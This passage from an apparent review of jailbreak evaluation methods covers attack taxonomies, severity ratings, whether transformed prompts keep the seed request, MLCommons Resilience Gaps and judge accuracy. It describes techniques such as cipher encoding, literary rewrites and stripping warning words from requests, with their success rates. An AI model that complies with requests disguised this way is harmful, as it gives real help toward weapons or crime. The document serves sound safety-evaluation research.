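The taxonomy of attacks has 507 leaves, of which 106 are placeholders for attacks that seem possible but that no paper in the collection mentioned. Each leaf also belongs to one cell of a grid, with four rows for what the attacker wants, such as harmful content or stolen data, and six columns for the defence that the attack gets past.

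Iyer and colleagues found that three major benchmarks together cover at most 6 of the 24 cells. HarmBench covers four, two of them partially. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test AI agents against prompt injection, both cover the same two cells.

For jailbreaks, the gap is much smaller than the 25% figure suggests, because most of the untested cells concern other aims, such as running up a company's computing costs. HarmBench's four cells contain 364 of the 377 leaves in the row for getting past safety training. However, a benchmark counts as covering a cell even if it tests very little of it. One of those four cells has 125 leaves, while HarmBench has 18 attack methods in total. The audit is therefore good at finding whole classes of attack that nobody tests, but it can't show how thoroughly a benchmark tests the rest.

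Attacks that fit more than one cell are also a problem for the grid. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test whether hidden instructions can make an agent leak data, yet the taxonomy has no leaves in the cell for that combination. Iyer and colleagues placed nearly all attacks that use hidden instructions in the row for hijacking a system, probably including the data thefts.

### How often annotators agree

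A single label is useful only if different people choose the same one. Iyer and colleagues had two annotators classify 115 attacks independently. They chose the same cell for 86.1% of them. For the leaves, the paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. Kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A score of 0.70 is respectable for a choice among hundreds of leaf categories, but it would be much closer to 1 if every attack had one obvious place.

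Two language models that classified the same 200 attacks agreed on the attacker's aim for 94.5% of them but on the exact cell for only 80.5%. Most of their disagreements were about the technique, which the MLCommons tree also sorts by. These were named attacks described in papers, and a labeller who has only a prompt may find the choice harder.

Sorokoletova and colleagues give no figure for agreement between their human annotators, but they tested whether GPT-5 could recover the human labels from 91 successful conversations. On average, it found 22% of the family labels without the taxonomy and 26% with it. Labelling is evidently still difficult when several labels are allowed. The kappa of 0.80 in FAR.AI's report measures how well two people agreed on whether a response was harmful, not on which techniques a prompt contained.

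The prompt with a persona, a story and encoded words would have a different record in each of the four catalogues, and each record is useful for answering a different question.

| Catalogue | Record of the prompt | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | One leaf, or none if no mechanism dominates | Has a model's resistance to this kind of attack changed since the last release? |
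| Timm and colleagues | A core strategy, an augmentation and a transformation | Which combinations get past this model, and which parts matter? |
| Sorokoletova and colleagues | Two families, one for personas and fiction and one for encoding | Which techniques do attackers use together? |
| Iyer and colleagues | One aim and one defence | Which kinds of attack do benchmarks fail to test? |

### Rating jailbreaks by severity

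These records are little help to a developer deciding which of fifty working jailbreaks to fix first. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November 2026 to rate jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, the scope of the jailbreak and how easy it is to use. Ferreira compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software.

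The three qualities can rank jailbreaks differently. Suppose anyone can copy jailbreak A and use it for almost any request, but the answers contain little that isn't in a public library. Jailbreak B takes skill and works on fewer requests, but it provides real help with a weapon. On invented scales from 1 to 10, A might score 1 for capability, 9 for scope and 9 for ease, while B scores 9, 4 and 3. Adding the scores puts A first, by 19 to 16, but multiplying them puts B first, by 108 to 81. Which jailbreak gets fixed first can therefore depend on how a rating combines the scores, even when everyone agrees on the scores themselves.

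FAR.AI's test roughly measures two of these qualities. Its 75% threshold measures scope within a domain, and its cost estimate shows how easy a jailbreak is to find, though not how easy it is to use afterwards. Timm and colleagues did not directly assess whether the harmful answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker, so their count of universal jailbreaks is an incomplete guide to severity.

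There were similar proposals before the Forum's. When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available again in mid-2026, it published an early draft of a severity framework it was developing with partner organisations. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases its score partly on how many models and companies a jailbreak affects, and partly on how easily someone can redirect it to a new purpose. The number of models affected matters more to someone deciding whether to warn the whole industry than to a developer with one model to repair.

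A shared scale might also help settle disputes between developers and the outsiders who report jailbreaks to them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave says that developers contest the severity of findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which reports such findings, so this is one side's account. The two sides could still disagree under a shared scale, particularly about the capability gained, which takes specialist knowledge to judge.

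Severity can change while the prompt stays the same. If an old jailbreak still works on a more capable model, the attacker may gain more than before, so the severity rating should rise. Severity is therefore a poor basis for tracking one kind of attack over several years, as the MLCommons tree is meant to do.

A severity rating also depends little on whether a change is adversarial or neutral. If a common typo made a model give real help with a weapon, the typo would score very high for ease of use, because people could make it by accident.

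## Whether the transformed prompt still makes the same request

Attack catalogues and severity ratings both rest on the assumption that a transformed prompt makes the same request as the seed prompt. If it doesn't, comparing a model's responses to the two prompts reveals little about its safeguards. For example, a model behaves correctly if it refuses a harmful request but answers a much milder version. When a transformation scrambles the request, the model may give no harmful answer because it failed to understand the prompt.

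Transforming the request about the tablecloth can go wrong in similar ways. If someone rewrites it as a question about how people cared for linen in the past, the new prompt no longer asks how to remove a stain. If someone scrambles the letters and the model replies with advice about table tennis, the prompt still contains the request, but the model couldn't unscramble it. Finally, the model may understand the version about the waiter but write only that he removed the stain before the guests noticed, without explaining how.

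A jailbreak test therefore has to meet three conditions. The transformed prompt must preserve the harmful goal, the model must be able to understand it, and the response must be useful for that goal. Let $g$ be the share of transformed prompts that preserve the goal, $u$ the share of those that the model understands, $c$ the share of those that it agrees to answer, and $s$ the share of its answers that would be useful. If the judge makes no mistakes and counts only answers that serve the original goal, then

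$$\text{ASR} = g \times u \times c \times s$$

With invented values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, the attack success rate is 18%, which makes the model look fairly safe even though it agreed to answer 60% of the harmful requests it understood. That 60% is $c$, the only one of the four values that measures the model's willingness to refuse.

Rewriting errors can also make a model look less safe. A rewritten prompt may ask for more detail than the seed did, or for something more harmful. A judge that isn't given the seed may then count the answer as a successful attack, even though the baseline test did not include that request.

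### Checking the prompts

The simplest precaution is to choose seed prompts that are likely to make the same request after a transformation. For version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues started with about 12,000 public prompts from AILuminate and ran them on 12 models. They kept prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two models, then ranked them by how many models had responded safely. Two people reviewed the top 75 prompts for each hazard and chose 24, favouring short, direct and grammatical requests with a clear harmful objective.

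This review takes place before anyone transforms the prompts, so it can't confirm that a particular transformation worked. Maple and colleagues also replace invalid or incomplete transformations. That should catch a garbled or truncated prompt, but a fluent one that asks for slightly less than the seed is harder to spot.

The way they configured the attacks provides an indirect check on whether the transformed prompts still make the same request. They tried different settings on about 15 other prompts and kept the settings with the highest success rates across three models, as judged by people and language models. Settings that destroyed the request would usually have scored badly. But a weaker model may still fail to understand a prompt that those three could read.

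Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, set explicit rules for the transformed prompts themselves. Their Chinese safety benchmark, C-SafeQA, begins with 269 specific risks from an internal safety policy. Each risk appears once as a question and once as a statement, which gives 538 seeds. Yang and colleagues apply 21 transformations, including personas, split-up text, encodings and translation. Nine of these suit only statements, so the number of transformed prompts is

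$$9 \times 269 + 12 \times 538 = 8{,}877$$

Every transformation has to satisfy three quality constraints:

- The prompt must keep the seed's risky subject, action, target and "judgment direction". A sentence that praises smoking and one that condemns it have the same subject but opposite directions.
- The prompt must use a clear attack mechanism, so a mere paraphrase doesn't qualify.
- The method must test an identifiable ability, such as recognising a risk in another language.

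Only the constraint on the seed's content addresses whether the request stays the same. Yang and colleagues also had reviewers check whether each transformed prompt kept the seed's meaning and was valid Chinese. The final count includes every permitted combination of seed and method, so if the reviewers found faulty prompts, someone must have repaired or replaced them.

This check is more thorough than most, but it can miss a change in the task. In one published example, the user asks a model to translate a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers as scaremongering. The model translates it faithfully, and the benchmark labels the response unsafe because it repeats a harmful message without correcting it.

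The transformed prompt keeps the subject and direction of the claim, but it asks the chatbot to repeat the claim in translation rather than inviting a reply. A model could sensibly dispute the claim when it is stated and translate it when asked. The label makes sense for a company that never wants its chatbot to produce such text, but it is weaker evidence that the translation got a harmful request past a safeguard.

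Yang and colleagues tested four models and found that 0.93% to 3.35% of responses to the seeds were unsafe, depending on the model, compared with 11.68% to 30.05% of responses to the transformed prompts. They warn that this isn't a matched comparison. Statements make up half of the seeds but about 64% of the transformed prompts, because nine of the methods work only on statements.

Testers can also score how well each transformed prompt preserves the seed's intent. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) uses a scale from 1, for a completely different intent, to 5, for an identical one. A prompt scores 2 if it is on a related topic but has lost the intent, and 4 if it expresses the full intent indirectly. Before giving the prompts to any model, a tester could use these scores to discard those that have drifted from the seed's intent. The scale does not measure whether a particular model can understand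 the prompts that remain.

Preserving a seed prompt's goal is useful only if that goal was clearly harmful to begin with. Most of the political requests that Chouldechova and colleagues examined were not clearly harmful, although an earlier study had reported its highest jailbreak success rate on the political requests.

### Judging the response against the original request

Under Xu and colleagues' rule, the judge compares the response with the seed, not with the transformed prompt. If a transformation turns a request for weapon instructions into a question about the history of weapons, a good historical answer doesn't fulfil the seed's harmful intent, so the attack fails.

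This rule prevents many false successes, but it gives a refusal, a confused reply and a helpful answer to a milder question the same score of 0. To find out why an attack failed, evaluators have to record which of these happened.

Maple and colleagues give their judge the seed as context when an attack has obscured the request. If the response is itself encoded, they make a reasonable effort to decode it and score the meaning a user could extract. They then rate the response on two scales, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. For most hazards, the top score on either scale makes a response unsafe. For example, a response that endorses a violent act can count as unsafe even if it gives no practical help.

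Yang and colleagues separately recorded whether unsafe responses had medium or high practical value. Across seed and transformed prompts combined, the share with medium or high value ranged from 38% for Qwen3.5 to 65% for Kimi-K2.5. The rest may still have been harmful, since insults and propaganda do harm without giving instructions. But practical value matters when interpreting their most successful transformations, which used acrostics, texts whose initial characters spell out a message. In one version, the user supplies a risky phrase and the model writes lines around it. For this version, 70% of responses were unsafe, although the user already had the phrase.

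Encoded text is harder to judge. Yang and colleagues labelled 465 responses "disputed" because they couldn't settle on safe or unsafe, and 365 of these came from the two transformations that encode the prompt or the answer.

### When the model can't read the prompt

The clearest evidence on comprehension comes from Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*. They rewrote prompts with a simple letter-substitution code. Such a code can be reversed exactly:

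$$T^{-1}(T(q)) = q$$

The transformed prompt therefore contains everything in the original, which makes it very hard to argue that the goal has changed. Li and colleagues point out that reversibility alone doesn't guarantee that meaning survives, so they also tested whether models could use the coded text. They gave each model ordinary tasks and harmful requests, in plain English and in coded form, and decoded any coded answers before scoring them.

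At first, GPT-4.1 mini couldn't use the code. It scored between 79% and 91% on three sets of plain questions but 0% on the coded versions, and it gave no harmful answers to coded requests. An ordinary jailbreak test would have recorded perfect resistance to this attack, when the model had only failed to read the prompts.

Li and colleagues then taught models the code, either by training them further or by putting examples in the prompt. The table shows results for the trained models, with school-level maths problems as the test of comprehension.

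| Model | Maths score, plain | Maths score, coded | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, before training | 85.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, after training | 83.0% | 88.0% | 13.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on harmless examples only | 67.0% | 64.3% | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with 10% harmful examples | 63.3% | 64.3% | 3.7% | 67.7% |
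| Qwen2.5 7B, trained with 10% harmful examples | 75.0% | 4.7% | 3.7% | 67.0% |

Once GPT-4.1 mini could read the code, it did maths about as well in code as in English but was far more likely to answer a harmful request in code. Gemini 3 Flash learned the code from examples in the prompt. Its scores on ordinary tasks differed by at most 7.3 percentage points between plain and coded questions, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0% to 12.0%.

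The 74.3% figure for GPT-4.1 mini probably overstates the effect of the code alone, because its training also included coded harmful examples. The version of Llama 3 trained only on harmless examples is a better test of that effect. Its rate still rose by almost 39 percentage points, so the model had learned to read the code without learning to refuse harmful requests written in it.

Li and colleagues also corrupted the coded prompts by deleting characters at random. With 5% of the text affected, Llama 3 solved 62% of the maths problems and gave harmful answers to 64% of the harmful requests. At 20%, both figures were about 18%, and at 40% both were close to zero. Someone who saw only the results for the harmful requests might have concluded that deleting characters made the model safer.

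Maths scores and the rate of harmful answers don't always fall together, though. When Li and colleagues inserted characters instead, the heaviest corruption reduced the maths score to zero but left the rate of harmful answers at 36%. Qwen2.5 failed almost all the coded maths problems but still answered two thirds of the coded harmful requests. A likely explanation is that maths problems depend on exact numbers, whereas a model can respond to a harmful request after picking up only the gist. A maths test can therefore understate how much of a request a model has understood.

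The same problem affects ordinary jailbreak benchmarks. Maple and colleagues suggest that their encoding attacks may have done poorly because some models couldn't interpret them, which could also help explain why some systems had small or negative Resilience Gaps.

### Rewriting a request as literature or theology

No rule can reverse a free rewrite, so it is much harder to show that the rewritten prompt still makes the same request. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a relatively limited kind of rewrite, pairing harmful prose requests with verse versions intended to have the same meaning. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to five more elaborate styles and tested 31 models.

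The original AILuminate prompts got unsafe answers 3.84% of the time, while the reported overall rate for the benchmark was 55.75%. In the detailed results, the rate for the transformed prompts alone is slightly different, at 55.14%. Success rates ranged from 37% to 65% across the five styles, and from 9.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 81% (Gemini 3 Flash) across individual models.

Galisai and colleagues aimed to keep the harmful goal and hazard category fixed and change only the presentation. A language model, DeepSeek V3.2, first rewrote each seed in one of the styles, for example as a story, a bureaucratic document or a theological debate. A fixed template then added a task, such as interpreting the text or translating it into clearer language. They intended the task to lead the tested model to the same kind of answer as a direct question would.

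The rewriting probably preserves the general subject of most prompts, but Galisai and colleagues do not report having human reviewers or a second model check the results. DeepSeek V3.2 could have softened a request, dropped a detail or added one.

The added task is a bigger concern because it specifies what the answer should look like. Some templates call for a protocol, a set of practical steps. If the seed requested only an opinion or a brief explanation, the transformed prompt requires an answer that is more detailed and more likely to count as unsafe. A template can also require less than the seed did. The least successful style embeds the request in a rambling memoir, and the model's task is to analyse the narrator and infer what they will do next. A prediction about a character is further from usable instructions than a protocol is, so the style's lower success rate may not mean that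 models were better at refusing it.

The judges couldn't correct for any of this. Three language models labelled each response, but they were given only the response, not the original request, so their labels could identify harmful material but not whether it was the material requested in the seed. They were also instructed to choose "unsafe" when uncertain. DeepSeek V3.2 was both a judge and the rewriter, and all three judges were among the models tested.

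Election advice had the highest success rate of any hazard, at 69%. It falls under specialised advice, a category that MLCommons left out of its own jailbreak benchmark. Under the MLCommons standard, a model may answer such questions fully if it adds a disclaimer, and Maple and colleagues saw little point in testing whether an attacker could remove the disclaimer. It isn't clear what harmful goal a transformation of these prompts is supposed to preserve.

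Even so, changes in the request are unlikely to explain the whole increase of about 51 percentage points. Unsafe answers became more common for every hazard, including violent crime, where the rate on the transformed prompts was 60%. The results are good evidence that elaborate literary prompts can draw harmful text from models that refuse plain requests, but weaker evidence about how often a model will answer *the same* request in a different style. To measure that, Galisai and colleagues could ask people to compare a sample of the prompts with their seeds, and then have judges score the responses against the seeds.

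### Seeds that contain their own warning

The comparison can also fail because of the seed prompt. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue that the standard collections of harmful prompts are full of words that make bad intent obvious. They found many phrases like "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught" in HarmBench and AdvBench, another widely used collection. They argue that someone who really wanted such help would rarely describe it so openly.

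If they are right, a low rate of unsafe answers on the seeds may show only that models recognise these words. Almost any transformation that removes the words, even a paraphrase not meant as an attack, would then look like a powerful attack.

Golchin and Wetter rewrote the requests without the overt language, aiming to keep the harmful intent and all relevant details, and tested ten models. The average success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench, from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench, and from 3.5% to 88.1% on StrongREJECT, which they hadn't used to develop the method. These figures come from one rewrite per request, before any search for more effective wording.

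Their scoring handles changes of goal better than Galisai and colleagues' scoring does. The judge received a description of the original harmful intent and rated each response for both harm and practical usefulness. A response to a rewrite that had lost the intent was supposed to get a safer rating. An attack counted as successful only if the response was both harmful and practical, while responses to the unmodified seeds only had to be harmful. This stricter standard for the rewrites makes the increase more convincing. However, the same model, GPT-5.1, wrote the rewrites and judged the responses, so it could have overlooked its own mistakes.

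More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are also nearly identical to at least one other, by a measure of similarity in meaning. Golchin and Wetter removed close matches and had 207 prompts left. A model that recognises one prompt in a group of near-copies will probably recognise the others, so the baseline partly counts the same success several times.

The rewriting changed more than the warning words, so the experiment doesn't show that those words alone cause the refusals. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared existing AdvBench prompts with and without such words. One model refused every prompt in both groups, while another refused 66% of those with the words and 59% of those without. Together, the results suggest that models can often recognise a fairly direct harmful request without the most obvious warning words, but have much more trouble when the wording also disguises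 what the user wants.

Golchin and Wetter's claim about real attackers is also uncertain. They support it with earlier research on deception and computer security, but don't compare the seeds with a sample of real attempts to misuse chatbots. Some people who want help with something harmful surely ask bluntly, at least at first. A blunt seed can therefore represent these users even though it represents careful attackers poorly.

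The MLCommons seeds could have a similar problem, although Golchin and Wetter didn't test them. Maple and colleagues favour short, direct requests that most models handle safely. Such requests make it easier to check that a transformation has preserved the goal, but they may also be unusually easy to recognise.

Testers could answer the criticism by using two seeds for each harmful goal, one with overt warning words and one that makes the same request just as directly in neutral language. People who hadn't written the seeds would confirm that the two requests were the same. Testers would then run both seeds as baselines and apply the same transformations to each. If models refused the two versions about equally often, the warning words would matter little. But suppose a model gave unsafe answers to 4% of the overt seeds, 30% of the neutral ones and 55% of the transformed prompts, whichever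 seed they came from. The transformation would then raise the rate by 25 percentage points over the neutral seeds, about half of the 51-point rise that testers would find if they used only overt seeds.

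## What a rise in unsafe answers can be attributed to

Even when a benchmark has good seeds and the attacked versions make the same requests, a rise in unsafe answers can have several causes. The attack may have got past the model's safeguards. Almost any rewording might also have changed some of the answers, and the judge may make more mistakes on the unusual responses that attacked prompts tend to produce. A tester can rule out a cause only by keeping it the same for the original and attacked prompts or by measuring it separately.

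### The paired test

Goel and colleagues introduced a paired test in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark. They send a system each seed as written, then attacked versions of the same seed. The same judge labels both sets of responses, and the same grading rules turn the labels into scores. Attacked prompts from a separate collection might have drawn more unsafe answers just because their requests were more harmful.

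The Resilience Gap is the share of safe responses to the seeds minus the share of safe responses to their attacked versions:

$$\text{RG} = S_{\text{seed}} - S_{\text{attack}}$$

If 90% of a model's responses to the seed prompts are safe but only 70% of its responses to the attacked versions are, the Resilience Gap is 20 percentage points.

Now suppose the tester also sends neutral rewordings of the same seeds, such as plain paraphrases, and 87% of the responses are safe. Rewording alone then accounts for 3 of the 20 points, and only 17 exceed ordinary variation:

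$$S_{\text{seed}} - S_{\text{attack}} = (S_{\text{seed}} - S_{\text{neutral}}) + (S_{\text{neutral}} - S_{\text{attack}})$$

The rate of safe responses to neutral rewordings could also be higher than the baseline. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, when ordinary rewording had a significant effect, it usually reduced unsafe answers. If neutral rewordings drew safe responses 93% of the time, the attacks would account for 23 points, more than the whole gap.

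The gap is also a net figure, because an attack can make some responses unsafe and others safe:

$$\text{RG} = p_{\text{safe}\to\text{unsafe}} - p_{\text{unsafe}\to\text{safe}}$$

If attacks turn 8% of a system's responses from safe to unsafe and none from unsafe to safe, its gap is 8 points. The gap is also 8 points if attacks turn 20% unsafe and 12% safe, although they then change four times as many responses. Goel and colleagues therefore propose counting the changes in each direction. They suggest that many changes in both directions mean a system's ordinary safety and its resistance to attacks are fairly independent.

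### The missing neutral condition

Neither version of the MLCommons benchmark includes neutral rewordings. Translation was one of the attacks in version 0.5, so the gap includes any ordinary effect of changing the language. Akinode and colleagues also test only two conditions in TukaBench, the original prompt and an attacked version. Machado and colleagues don't test a plain paraphrase either.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tests harmful requests from HarmBench in 60 languages and reports results for the main wording and for paraphrases separately. The paraphrases had a lower overall success rate on six of seven models, though they succeeded more often than the main wording in 6 to 30 of the 60 languages, depending on the model. On requests from another collection, WildGuard, paraphrasing raised the success rate. The effect of neutral rewording evidently depends on the seed requests,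 so researchers can't use another study's figure for their own benchmark.

Some benchmarks vary their wording. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes SORRY-Bench, for example, as covering "diverse linguistic formulations" of unsafe requests. But varied wording provides a neutral condition only if the designer separates ordinary rewordings from attacks and applies both to the same seeds. Jailbreak benchmarks that report results for the original seeds, the ordinary rewordings and the attacks side by side are hard to find.

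### From version 0.5 to version 1.0

MLCommons published version 0.5 in October 2025 and version 1.0 a year later. Both use the paired test, but almost everything else changed.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Text systems tested | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Seed prompts | 1,200 | 264 |
| Hazard categories | 12 | 11 |
| Unsafe responses to seeds | 20.1% | 11.08% |
| Unsafe responses under attack | 39.9% | 18.65% |
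| Resilience Gap | 19.8 points | 7.57 points |

All 39 systems in version 0.5 did worse under attack, and 35 dropped at least one grade on a five-grade scale. The results depended heavily on the choice of attacks. All but one of the techniques lowered at least one system's share of safe responses by more than 30 points, but all but one also raised that share for at least one system. Goel and colleagues weighted the techniques equally, so each weak technique they included reduced the measured overall drop in safety.

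As Maple and colleagues warn, the smaller gap in version 1.0 doesn't show that models improved, because the systems, seeds, attacks and judge all differ between the two versions. The paired test allows comparisons only within each version.

For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues used recent download counts to select open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They allowed one system per company in each of two size classes. They kept only seeds that had already drawn unsafe responses from some models, so the 11.08% baseline doesn't estimate how often these systems answer plain harmful requests in general.

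The systems differed greatly by size. The three "Accessible" systems, with no more than 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points. If all eight systems count equally, the five "Large" ones must have averaged

$$\frac{8 \times 7.57 - 3 \times 21}{5} \approx -0.5$$

The attacks thus made the larger systems no less safe on average, and the overall rise came from the three small ones.

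Maple and colleagues call the difference between the size classes preliminary, and it depends heavily on how one model is classified. Gemma 4 31B Instruct, which appeared safer under attack, is right at the boundary and counts as Large. Moving it to the Accessible class would cut that class's average from about 21 points to less than 16.

Maple and colleagues had also used one of the small systems, Qwen 2.5 7B, to help create the test. It wrote prompts for one attack, and it was among three models on which they tried out settings for all the attacks. They noticed the overlap after running the benchmark, kept the results, and acknowledged that Qwen's gap may be too large. Removing the attack that Qwen helped to write could lower Qwen's rate of unsafe responses by at most a tenth of its rate of safe ones. But this limit doesn't account for the other attacks, because Maple and colleagues chose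 their settings partly based on how well those settings worked on Qwen.

### Which attacks and hazards produced the rise?

Role-play and template jailbreaks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas 32.8%. The rates for encoding tricks, direct overrides and both categories of perturbation ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. MLCommons reports results for eleven of its twelve attacks, leaving out the one based on context framing because the judge couldn't evaluate the responses properly.

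The perturbation attacks, which change spelling and wording, most resemble what ordinary users do. Their rates of unsafe answers were only about 1 to 4 percentage points above the 11.08% baseline for unmodified seeds. A neutral condition would be especially useful here, because ordinary typos and paraphrases might produce a difference of this size, or none at all.

The results for individual hazards show how much a gap depends on its baseline.

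| Hazard | Unsafe on seeds | Unsafe under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Under attack, the rate of unsafe answers was between 14.78% and 22.66% for all eleven hazards, although baselines ranged from 1.56% to 20.31%. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks can increase unsafe answers most where models refuse most often. That is plausible, but the rates would also converge if the judge wrongly flagged a similar share of responses to attacks for every hazard.

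Some of the baselines rest on very few responses. With 24 seeds and eight systems, the baseline for violent crimes has 192 responses, so 1.56% is three responses. The baseline for a single system has 264 responses, which at a rate of 11% gives a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The 3.3-point gap for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B may therefore be noise, although pairing the prompts should reduce the noise somewhat.

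### Systems that looked safer under attack

The three systems with negative gaps were all Large: Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. They may have refused the jailbreak because of its form or failed to understand it, but Maple and colleagues also consider that the judge may have failed to decode harmful responses. They can't distinguish between these causes from their results.

The choice of seeds could also have contributed, because each seed's original wording had already drawn unsafe responses from at least two models. Some of those responses may have depended on the exact wording, which the attacks change. If so, even a harmless paraphrase would tend to make the systems look safer.

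Each explanation suggests a different test.

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The system couldn't understand the attacked prompt | Give it ordinary tasks in the same form |
| The judge missed harmful responses | Have people read a sample of the responses it called safe |
| The system refused the form of the jailbreak | Put harmless requests in the same form and count the refusals |
| The seed's wording was unusually effective | Test neutral rewordings of the seed |

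These causes can also affect systems with positive gaps. Attacks might raise the rate of unsafe answers by 15 points on the prompts a system understands, while prompts it can't read reduce the overall gap to 5 points. The offsetting effects become noticeable when they are large enough to make the gap negative.

### When two success rates can be compared

A paired test compares one system with itself, but readers often want to know which of two systems is safer or which of two attacks is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical analogy to explain why such comparisons are difficult. Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an older treatment's three-year rate would not show which is better, however many patients took part, because the two rates measure different things.

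An attack success rate estimates a probability that depends on three choices: what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker might have, and what resources and constraints the attacker works under. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable probabilities and the tester has measured both accurately. If either condition fails, a larger sample won't make the rates comparable.

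**Unequal attempts.** The method that had 392 responses per seed, against one for its rival, varies how randomly a model chooses its words. Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of this variation by sampling 49 responses under each of the method's 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with randomness.

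More randomness made success less likely for many prompts but gave a small chance to others that had almost none before. Most of the apparent benefit of changing the settings therefore came from the extra tries.

The same problem affects baselines. The study that supplied the 160 seed prompts gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request but sent each unmodified request only once. On Llama 2 7B, its best jailbreak reached 88%, slightly more than the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues got by repeating the unmodified requests. Most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%, so repeating the unmodified requests may have worked better than they did. The comparison is inexact because the two studies used different judges and the repeated requests were run at an unusually random setting.

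In the repeated-request experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, which used a standard setting, each of the three judges counted at least half the requests as successes. When the same requests were tried only once, no judge counted any of them as a success. The paper recommends reporting two baselines, one with a single try and one with as many tries as the attack.

Changing the number and arrangement of tries can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the Vicuna model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a fixed science-fiction template by 64% to 32%. When the template got five tries instead of one, and the rewriting attack got one chain of revisions instead of five, the template won by 66% to 16%.

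MLCommons avoids this problem in its overall scores by reporting the share of individual responses that are unsafe. Sending several attacked versions of a seed makes the average more precise but doesn't raise it. If one successful attack counted against the whole seed, the same data would produce a much larger gap.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest an even stronger baseline, which randomly edits the request before each new try. This control is close to a neutral rewording condition, although other researchers use the same edits as an attack. If a new jailbreak can't beat random edits with the same number of tries, its results are not evidence that its particular mechanism adds anything.

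**Unsuitable prompts.** A paired test doesn't correct for seeds that aren't harmful. Suppose half the seeds are harmless, the model answers all of those with and without the attack, and the judge counts every answer as a success. If the attack raises the success rate on the harmful seeds from 0% to 40%, the reported rate rises from 50% to 70%. The test overstates the baseline by 50 percentage points and shows a rise of 20 points instead of 40.

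Maple and colleagues couldn't always reproduce the published success rates of the attacks they chose. They note that studies define success differently: some count any response without an explicit refusal, others require a real attempt to answer, and others require the answer to fulfil the harmful request. Older attacks may also work less well on newer models.

In an extreme example, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* translated harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, sent them to three small models, and translated the responses back into English. The attack's measured success rate was 96.0% using a rule that checked for refusal phrases, 62.7% using a trained classifier, and 2.7% using a language model that assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses merely translated the request, so they contained no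 refusal but were useless to an attacker.

### How often judges are wrong

Judges can also disagree when they are meant to measure much the same thing. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) ran six published judging methods on 730 responses that people had already labelled. Five of the methods rely on a general language model, and Mu used the same model for all five, so differences between their results came from the methods.

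The best method, JADES, matched the human labels on 92.3% of a set of 400 responses. It breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the response answers each. StrongREJECT matched the labels on 89.5% and HarmBench's classifier on 88.3%. The methods from JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar, which give one overall verdict, did noticeably worse.

The other set contained 330 responses without explicit refusals, of which people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. JADES again did best, with 95.2% agreement. The JailbreakBench method reached 85.5%, while a judge that called every response a failure would have scored 78%. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench flagged about 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Because these errors partly cancel out, the resulting success rate would be 26%, close to the 22% given by the human labels, even though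 more than a third of the flagged responses were mistakes.

JADES came first on both datasets. It may have had an advantage on the larger one, which its developers created, but the developers of a rival method built the other.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models to plain and attacked requests. On a balanced sample of these responses, existing judges did little better than chance. HarmBench's classifier agreed with people 88.3% of the time in Mu's larger set, but here its accuracy on responses to plain requests ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another.

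Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most obvious refusals. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90 obvious refusals and gets half of 10 difficult responses right. Its accuracy is 95% on all 100 but only 50% on the difficult ones. The lower figure exaggerates how often the judge is wrong in ordinary use, but an attack's measured success depends on the difficult responses.

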